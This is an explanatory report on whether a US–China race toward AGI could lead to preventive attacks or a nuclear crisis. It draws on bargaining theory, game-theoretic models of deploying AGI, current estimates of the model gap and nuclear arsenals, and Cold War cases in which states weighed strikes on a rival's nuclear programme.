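# Military and nuclear dangers of an AI arms race between major powers

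## The rivals, their weapons and the terms of the debate

The United States and China are competing to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and analysts of international security increasingly ask whether that competition could lead to threats, attacks or a nuclear crisis. They worry about what a government might do if it believed that a rival would soon have AI so powerful that no army or arsenal could offset it. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Russia is a minor player in AI, but it also matters because it holds the world's largest stockpile of usable warheads.

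### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as AI with human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define it as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The difference matters because a few academics already maintain that AGI has arrived, and two governments could disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

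Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual argument that it could follow quickly from AGI is that AI capable of AI research would help design a better model, which would then do better research and help design the next one. Improvements in chips and chip production might also contribute to this feedback loop, which is called an intelligence explosion. If it happened, a lead of a few months at the start could become an enormous lead by the end. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering is now done with AI coding agents. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which are slow. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now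 expect AGI within a decade.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence would gain one. CNAS doubts that AGI would be enough, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that conversion might sometimes fail. Nuclear powers would be the hardest to coerce, because they could still destroy an enemy's cities however good its software was.

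That is why so much of the debate borrows its vocabulary from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its gain, such as retaliation for an attack. Compellence means using a threat to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. The United States used compellence in 1962, when it blockaded Cuba and threatened force until the Soviet Union agreed to take its missiles off the island. Compellence tends to be harder than deterrence because the target has to back down in public. A threat meant to make a rival shut off an AI project that is already running would also be compellence.

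Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. States get it by putting missiles on submarines or trucks, or by building more silos than an enemy can be sure of hitting. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. As one side gets better at counterforce, the other can rely less on its second strike and has more reason to worry in a crisis.

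A state makes a preventive attack when it expects its rival to be stronger later. For example, it might bomb a neighbour's half-built reactor years before the reactor could yield material for a bomb. A state makes a preemptive attack when it believes its rival is about to strike. For example, it might bomb a neighbour's airfields because it sees the neighbour's bombers fuelling for a raid. An unprovoked strike on a data centre to keep a rival from building AGI there would normally be preventive, because it would not be a response to an imminent attack.

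### The AI race in late 2026

The strongest AI models since 2023 have all come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay published by Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and technology, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other US laboratories led by six to nine months.

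To measure a lead "in months", testers take a new Chinese model, find the older American model with about the same scores, and count the months between the two releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, has done this several times. In April, CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its next comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), showed a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, the field with the most obvious military use, it matched an Anthropic model of February 2026, a lag of only four months.

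The answer depends heavily on which tests are included. On one public set of school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, within two points of every American model in the comparison. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting a software tool in a different programming language, it scored 41.7%, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so near-ties on public tests should be read with caution. CAISI is part of the US government, but its estimates are well within the range that Epoch AI found.

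Reports from autumn 2026 give mixed evidence on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, a report for the Associated Press, quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *ETNews* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come fourth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, had found Moonshot's previous model well below the latest frontier models at hacking. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could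 grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Six to nine months seems a fair reading of this evidence. But CAISI compares only models that companies have released, so its comparison leaves out whatever the laboratories are holding back, which is what a frightened government would most want to know about.

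The US AI industry is also more concentrated than China's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. No single company is therefore an obvious target for anyone trying to halt Chinese AI.

Chips are China's main weakness. Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a war there more likely. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Washington restricts their export to China. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity and that the gap is widening. Chinese laboratories rent or smuggle what they can, while their government presses them to buy domestic chips, which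 Wang thinks are at least a decade from approaching the best American ones. China has the advantage in electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 200 in the United States, so it could build data centres very fast if it ever solved its chip problem.

### Is China racing for AGI at all?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The same analysis describes Chinese companies as playing "a different game".

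Decent evidence supports that view. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) points to Xi Jinping's own account of his priorities, which is mostly about joining AI to industry and upgrading traditional manufacturing. American Affairs, a policy journal, suggests that the most influential Chinese school of thought treats AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity, to be spread through the economy rather than a race to be won.

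CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, takes the opposite view. Its assessment of Chinese scientific literature supported the country's public claim to be working towards AGI, and a separate CSET study of the city of Wuhan describes local AGI initiatives that expose AI to real-world problems as a route to general intelligence. This approach fits a belief, also described in *American Affairs* and mentioned in China's latest five-year plan, that AGI will come from "embodied" AI, such as robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, rather than from ever larger language models. A country taking this approach might appear to Washington not to be racing.

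Some of the disagreement is about words. The newsletter High Capacity points out that official Chinese documents use the term for AGI almost interchangeably with the term for ordinary AI. One set of measures from the Beijing city government has AGI in its title but offers the standard support for computing, data and models. Chinese founders are far less ambiguous, and several, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, talk openly about pursuing AGI.

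The two camps disagree partly because they look at different evidence. Those who say China is racing point to scientists, founders and a few local governments, while those who say it isn't point to Xi and the national plans. Both can be right. CNAS takes roughly this view, calling China's approach a "messy" mixture in which AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The danger remains even so, because a Chinese leadership with no AGI project of its own could still fear an American one, and an American president could act on a mistaken belief about what China was building.

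### Three arsenals and no treaty

The best public figures on nuclear forces come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, of which Russia and the United States held 83%. The figures below for deployed American and Russian warheads come from *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026); the rest are Kristensen and Korda's or are calculated from their totals.

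| | Usable warheads | Deployed on missiles or with aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | about 620 | perhaps up to 34 |

These figures are estimates, and they change. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads. Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

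China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. It had around 600 warheads at the start of 2025, and forecasters widely expect about 1,000 by 2030. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and by Kristensen and Korda's count it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. That may be starting to change, with a few warheads on mobile missiles during exercises and perhaps on a submarine at sea. China is also developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda read this as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. In July 2026 China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Its military researchers are already writing about the possibility that American AI could find its missiles.

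Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a world of three nuclear "peers", though for now the term overstates the size of China's arsenal. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A country with a smaller arsenal also has more to fear from a counterforce strike, because the attacker has fewer weapons to find.

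No treaty now limits the nuclear arsenals of any of the three countries. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China was never a party to it. Perry World House blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was still large enough, given China's build-up. The treaty's declarations, which gave outsiders official data on American and Russian deployed forces, ended with it, so the estimates in the table will probably become less accurate. Talks of some kind continue, including a summit of the three countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

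### From a feared lead to a war

The feared chain of events starts when one government concludes that a rival's AI will soon give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by exposing the missiles and submarines on which retaliation depends. The government looks for signs that a breakthrough is near, but the signs are ambiguous. It threatens or sabotages the rival's project, or puts its own nuclear forces on alert to show that it is serious. If that fails, it might attack data centres or chip plants, and the fighting might spread to bases and command systems that also serve nuclear weapons. Faulty output from either military's AI could make the crisis worse at any point.

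As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state has attacked a major power's AI programme to stop it, but the idea has reached policy circles. CNAS has recommended that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing AGI.

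## Why a feared AI lead could make an attack look rational

According to a well-known argument, a calm, well-informed government with no wish for conquest can still have reason to attack a rival that is about to become much stronger. A government that bombed its rival's data centres might therefore be acting on this reasoning rather than out of panic or ignorance, even though a war between the United States and China would probably harm both countries far more than it could benefit either.

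### Bargaining while power shifts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is so wasteful. Suppose one state has a 70% chance of winning a war over a disputed province, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the province by fighting. The stronger state should accept any deal that gives it more than 60% of the province, and the weaker state should accept any deal that leaves it more than 20%. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives the stronger state between 60% and 80% than with war.

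Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is private information. Each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court can enforce a great power's promise, and once the state is stronger it will want better terms.

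Fearon gives the example of German and Austrian leaders before 1914, who feared what Russia would do in the Balkans once its army had grown. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once stronger it would have pushed harder anyway, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon claims that this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, not that it started the First World War by itself. Fear of a rival's AI lead could likewise make a government take bigger risks in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

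In this account, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, and it may do so without expecting an invasion. China, for example, might expect to lose every serious dispute once the United States had superintelligence, even if Chinese leaders didn't think the Americans would use it to conquer them. The two governments can go to war even when they agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly.

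*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. The paper also notes that better information doesn't always reduce tensions. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Good intelligence about a rival's AI could have the same effect if it confirmed the worst fears.

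Powell describes another route to war that may also apply to AI. A state might fight because it expects deterring its rival indefinitely to cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A government that expected to spend enormous sums on AI every year just to avoid falling behind could be in that position.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year, and one of them is declining. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ from next year onwards. A war costs the declining state c a year and its rival k a year. Each state values a gain next year at d times the same gain this year, so receiving 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − d) today.

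If the declining state attacks now, it wins everything with probability p₁ and suffers losses c, so war is worth (p₁ − c)/(1 − d) to it.

If it waits, the most its rival can offer is everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rival could get 1 − p₂ − k a year by fighting, so it will never settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most p₂ + k a year. It should therefore attack if:

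(p₁ − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d/(1 − d) × (p₂ + k)

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 now to 0.2 next period, with war costs of 0.1 for each side and a discount factor of d = 0.9. Attacking now is worth (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to the declining state, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 9 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 3.7, so it attacks.

The declining state attacks even though both states would prefer a deal. If the rival promised it 0.55 a year for ever, that would be worth 5.5 to the declining state, more than the 5 it expects from war. The rival's remaining share would be worth 4.5, more than the 3 it would get from a war now. But from next year the rival could get 0.7 a year by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 0.45.

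If the same fall happens more slowly, in four yearly steps of 0.1, the rival can credibly let the declining state have everything for four years rather than one. The best peace is then worth about 5.4 to the declining state, which no longer gains by attacking.

The value of waiting also depends on bargaining power. Waiting is worth 3.7 only if the declining state gets the best terms its rival could credibly give. In Fearon's version, the rising state sets the terms and, from next year, leaves the declining state just enough to prevent a war. Here that would be 0.1 a year, which reduces the value of waiting to 1.9.

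The example is heavily simplified. It assumes that war is a single gamble that gives one side everything permanently, and that the costs of war recur every year, whereas Fearon treats them as a one-off loss. It also assumes that each government acts as a single decision-maker and knows all the numbers. The most important assumption for AI is that an attack means a war that settles the whole dispute. A raid on some data centres might only delay the shift in power by a few months, and would then be worth much less than 5.

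### Adding nuclear risk and doubt

Now suppose the war has a probability q of ending in a nuclear exchange in which the attacker loses 20, twice the value of everything in dispute. Attacking is then worth 5 − 20q, which is more than 3.7 only if q is below 6.5%. If the nuclear loss were 100, q would have to be below 1.3%.

Even the 6.5% limit favors the case for attacking, because it assumes that the nuclear danger disappears once the rival is ahead. That holds only if the rival's AI could stop nuclear retaliation. If a later war would be just as dangerous, the rival would also have reason to avoid it and would have to offer better terms. The limit then falls to about 3.4%. The argument for attacking therefore depends heavily on whether AI could disarm an arsenal, a question with its own literature.

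The shift might also never come, in which case the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and waiting is worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. Without any nuclear risk, attacking is then the better choice only if the government is more than about 64% sure that the shift is coming. This assumes that it has to decide now, because by next year either the shift has happened or the danger has passed. If the rival sets the terms, the threshold drops to about 14%. This wide range comes entirely from the assumption about who has the upper hand in negotiations.

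The table puts these pieces together, keeping the value of war at 5 before any nuclear loss and the loss itself at 20.

| What the declining state expects | Most that waiting is worth | Attack pays if nuclear risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| A certain fall from 0.6 to 0.2 | 3.7 | 6.5% |
| The same fall, but only 80% likely | 4.4 | 2.9% |
| The same fall, over four years | 5.4 | Never pays |
| The same fall, with the rival setting the terms | 1.9 | 15.5% |
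| A rival that can win for certain and at no cost | 1.0 | 20% |

In the last row, a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would accept about three times the nuclear risk that it would accept to avoid an ordinary decline. The numbers are invented, so the percentages are not real-world estimates. But they show which beliefs matter: that the shift is nearly certain, that it will be fast and close to total, and that a war now could probably be kept from going nuclear.

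Some writers on AI hold the first three of these beliefs. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that a country can compensate elsewhere for falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not for falling behind in superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem.

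### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) turned this reasoning against those who want the United States to race for superintelligence. On their reconstruction, the case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect China and Russia to treat an American project as a threat to their existence, and to think about attacking it before it is finished.

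Their argument holds only if the advantage arrives suddenly and superintelligence weakens nuclear retaliation. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, or see what was coming and interfere in time.

Katzke and Futerman argue that China or Russia might dare to attack the United States because the attack could be limited. It might use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip plants. The attacker might bet that Washington wouldn't respond with nuclear war, because Washington would also want to avoid one. Having non-nuclear options could even make an attack more likely, because it would look safer. In the worked example, an attacker who reasons this way believes that q is small.

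They see three ways in which a state could race without running a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might be unaware of what superintelligence would mean. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the main reason for racing against them would be gone.
- It might deceive its rivals about how far it had got. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because a project of that size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
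- Its rivals might be confident enough of winning that they wouldn't risk an attack. This would require a very close race, with nearly everything going into speed and no time to spare for safety.

The leading country gains little by racing if rivals can steal its work, but they have more reason to attack if they can't. Tight security might also mean putting the whole project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

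This seems to be a strong argument against accepting both premises and racing anyway, but it is weaker as a forecast of war because Katzke and Futerman put no probabilities on the steps. An attack that would be rational under some beliefs is still unlikely if few leaders hold those beliefs.

The exception for a close race may also matter more than they suggest. A government that is only months behind and thinks it can catch up has a good reason to keep developing its own AI instead of attacking. It doesn't have to expect to win, as long as it thinks it could survive coming second by a few months. If that is right, the danger of an attack grows as the gap widens, which is a problem for an American policy of widening it.

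Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. That makes agreed restraint at least possible in principle. Another recent model gives much less reason to hope for such restraint.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. "Preemption" here means deploying before the other state does. Neither state can attack the other, so the model bears on war only indirectly.

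Tan's point of comparison is a nuclear standoff. A state will launch a first strike only if success is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here V is the value of a successful strike to the attacker, and V* is the lowest value at which striking is worthwhile. I is the cost of carrying out the strike, π is the probability that it destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. A state that waits gets roughly zero, because the status quo survives. The formula therefore comes from setting the expected gain from striking, πV, equal to the expected damage, (1 − π)D, plus the cost, I.

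If I = 1, D = 100 and the chance of success π is 0.5, V* is (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102. Doubling the damage from retaliation raises V* to 202. Mutual deterrence restrains both sides because the more destructive a war would be, the more a state would have to gain before starting it. This restraint weakens quickly if first strikes become more reliable. With π at 0.9 and D at 100, V* is only about 12.

Tan then applies the same letters to AGI. V is now the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. D is the cost of the catastrophe if it isn't. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the benefits, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

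- For the state that deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For the other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, D, appears in both lines because runaway AI would harm everyone no matter who built it, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). With the same numbers as before and S = 0, that threshold is 2, however large D becomes.

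A state that asked whether deployment was worth the risk would deploy only if V were at least 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the suicide region, where both states rush to deploy even though each expects to end up worse off. A bigger catastrophe widens the region but doesn't slow either state down. Tan concludes that the AGI race lacks the restraint that the fear of nuclear retaliation provides.

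The algebra is right, but much of the result comes from the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy at the same level of risk. In the nuclear comparison, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace. If the other state instead deploys with probability r, and S is zero, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π. This gives Tan's answer of 2 when r is 1, but 12 when r is 0.9 and 52 when r is 0.5. Even a small chance that the rival will also hold back restores much of the restraint.

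Tan would presumably reply that the model starts with the race already under way, when each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model of the choice before a race begins, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of going first. Both results can be true. Whether the current race has reached the stage Tan's model assumes depends on what Washington and Beijing believe about each other, which no formula can determine.

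Tan doesn't discuss sabotage or bombing, but the model implies that a state losing the race could gain from either. In the example, a state that is sure to come second gets −50, because it wins none of the prize and faces a 50% chance of a catastrophe valued at −100. If it could reliably stop the leader from deploying AGI, it would gain from any attack whose expected harm to itself was less than 50. It might accept an almost 50% chance of a nuclear war as bad as the AGI catastrophe. This result depends on assuming that AGI has a 50% chance of causing disaster, but some people think the odds are about that bad.

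Tan shows that a state has an extra reason to deploy first if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, and that this reason grows with D. The same belief could also give the state a reason to attack its rival.

### Does the winner take everything?

Both arguments rest on an assumption about what happens to the state that comes second. In Tan's model, the rush continues even when that assumption is relaxed considerably. With the numbers above, a 40% share for the second state still leaves a suicide region from 10 to 170, and the region disappears only when the share gets very near half.

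The case for attacking is easier to overturn. In the bargaining example, attacking is no longer worthwhile if the declining state's later chance of winning stays above about 34%, even with no nuclear risk. A state that expects to be weaker but still hard to beat therefore has no reason to start a war.

There are good reasons to think this would be the more usual outcome. One is CNAS's point that a lead in AI may not convert into power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that modern militaries constantly adapt to each other, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win a war. AGI on the battlefield would also face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victories rare in wars between great powers. If policymakers accepted this, they would have less reason to race in secret or to attack.

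Fearon, whose theory of preventive war is the best known, also doubts that one of its main conditions would hold here. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Katzke and Futerman also limit their claim to superintelligence. They accept that if AGI spread gradually, the advantage might go to the country that used it best throughout its economy rather than the one that built it first.

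The record so far cannot settle whether an AI lead would give a country a decisive advantage. America's present lead hasn't let it dictate terms to China, but people who believe in a decisive advantage never expected it to come from models like today's. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, notes in a report on when early leads last that much of the debate rests on competing intuitions. It warns against both overreacting to a lead that would have faded and missing the conditions under which a lead becomes permanent.

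Espionage is another reason to doubt that a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think spying would make any advantage short-lived. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says American projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. Following progress isn't the same as copying it, but if China could steal even part of a breakthrough, it would have an option much less damaging to itself than war.

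### Why leaders may still not attack

Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a feared AI lead would end in preventive war, but give several reasons to doubt it. The simplest is that leaders may not believe in superintelligence. Nobody has seen it, and politicians are likely to treat it as science fiction. In the worked example, the attacker had to be at least 64% confident that a drastic shift was coming, or at least 14% confident on terms much worse for the attacker. The confidence of a president or general secretary with only a vague sense that AI is important may be far below both figures.

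IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, China may be less alarmed than the United States, even though it is behind and has more to fear.

Some political rhetoric does present the AI race as winner-takes-all. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a slogan about a technology race is weak evidence that he would risk a nuclear war over the result.

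Rendall and colleagues also question whether an attack would work. Cyberattacks might not be able to end a rival's AI programme, and there may be too many sites to bomb. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The worked example gave the attacker a 60% chance of total victory, but a real attacker might expect to lose some cities and set its rival back by a year.

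An attack would also be an act of desperation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over data centres, which look harmless. States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes before, but a government that bombed the United States or China would be attacking a country that could already destroy it.

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025). They examined three scenarios in which pressure for a preventive attack might build and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

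Burdette and Demelash consider what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter *Import AI*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. These are largely the same beliefs that made attacking the better choice in the worked example.

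Burdette and Demelash's most surprising finding is that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. They suggest worrying more about a leader that already has AGI and sees a rival about to catch up than about a frightened laggard bombing the leader, which is the scenario most of the debate focuses on.

The leader could plausibly have a reason to attack too, because in the bargaining model a leader whose chance of winning would drop from 0.9 to 0.5 is also a declining state. War is worth 8 to it and waiting is worth at most 6.4, so it would attack at any nuclear risk below 8%, slightly above the laggard's limit of 6.5%. The leader would also have much less doubt than the laggard about what AGI could do, because it would already be using it, and it might believe that its AI had made an attack safer.

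None of this makes war likely. Disbelief in superintelligence helps prevent an attack, but it could disappear quickly if one country's AI visibly began to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely at that point. They suggest that a government might then accept the kind of nuclear risk that the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis.

In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) asked whether people who advise governments about AI should make sure policymakers understand how powerful it could become, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. He noted that keeping leaders uninformed sounds crazy to most people, but that the case for informing them isn't conclusive, because the leaders most convinced of AI's power also have the strongest reason to attack.

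## What states have done when a rival neared a decisive weapon

Governments have faced this choice before, mostly over nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb. Many of these attacks came during ongoing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. In peacetime, states have considered such attacks far more often than they have carried them out, and none has bombed the nuclear programme of a great power.

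### The American monopoly and Russell's ultimatum

Between 1945 and August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it expected to lose that monopoly. The logic of preventive war favoured attacking the Soviet Union before that happened. In 1950, TIME's *Background For War* still listed arguments for and against such a war. The main argument in favour was that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater, even if it kept building more bombs than the Soviet Union.

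The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous for opposing wars, had proposed something close to this in 1945. He wanted the United States to lead a confederation that would control atomic weapons and grow into a world government. The Soviet Union would be free to join and would have time to decide. Russell thought war would be justified if it refused, and added that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find".

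Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell was making a conditional threat meant to prevent a war. But when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he replied that it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz's distinction is fair, but a threat like Russell's prevents war only if the other side gives in. If Stalin had refused, the Americans would have had to choose between attacking and admitting that they had bluffed. Albert Einstein wanted the same kind of world government, but would have set it up without the Soviets rather than threaten them.

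No American president adopted preventive war, and Truman publicly rejected it in 1950. There were moral objections, but the military case was also weak, because even a monopoly on atomic bombs had not given the United States a decisive strategic advantage. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948. A military review the next year concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

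The monopoly also ended earlier than Washington expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the first Soviet test would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviets tested a bomb the following month.

### Washington and the Chinese bomb

The United States went further in planning an attack on China. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test could be the worst event of the 1960s, and he mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed these discussions as talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show that they were more than that.

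In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme, or at least accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. Two weeks later the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for a plan to attack with conventional bombs. Their plan needed many flights, which is probably why they also suggested looking into a nuclear attack. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

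Much of the case against an attack came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could hit China and China could not hit the United States. In April 1964 he concluded that an attack would delay the Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground, behind better air defences. The Americans might not have found all the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in the region.

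On 15 September 1964, weeks before an election, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador again, without success. China carried out the test on 16 October.

American intelligence had been wrong about how China was making its bomb. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb and were watching a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium, which the plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January, though analysts thought that plant was behind schedule. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the most important plant running.

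Robert Johnson's forecast has proved largely accurate. China behaved cautiously with its nuclear weapons and kept its arsenal small for decades. But his reasoning depended on the United States remaining much stronger than China after the test, so it gives little reassurance to a government that expects its rival to use AI to disarm it.

### Moscow's threats in 1969

Five years later, it was the Soviet Union that asked the United States about attacking China. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) dates the start of the crisis to 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. Soviet radio stations broadcast warnings in Mandarin about the power of Soviet nuclear rockets. In June, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 18 August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over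 lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those facilities.

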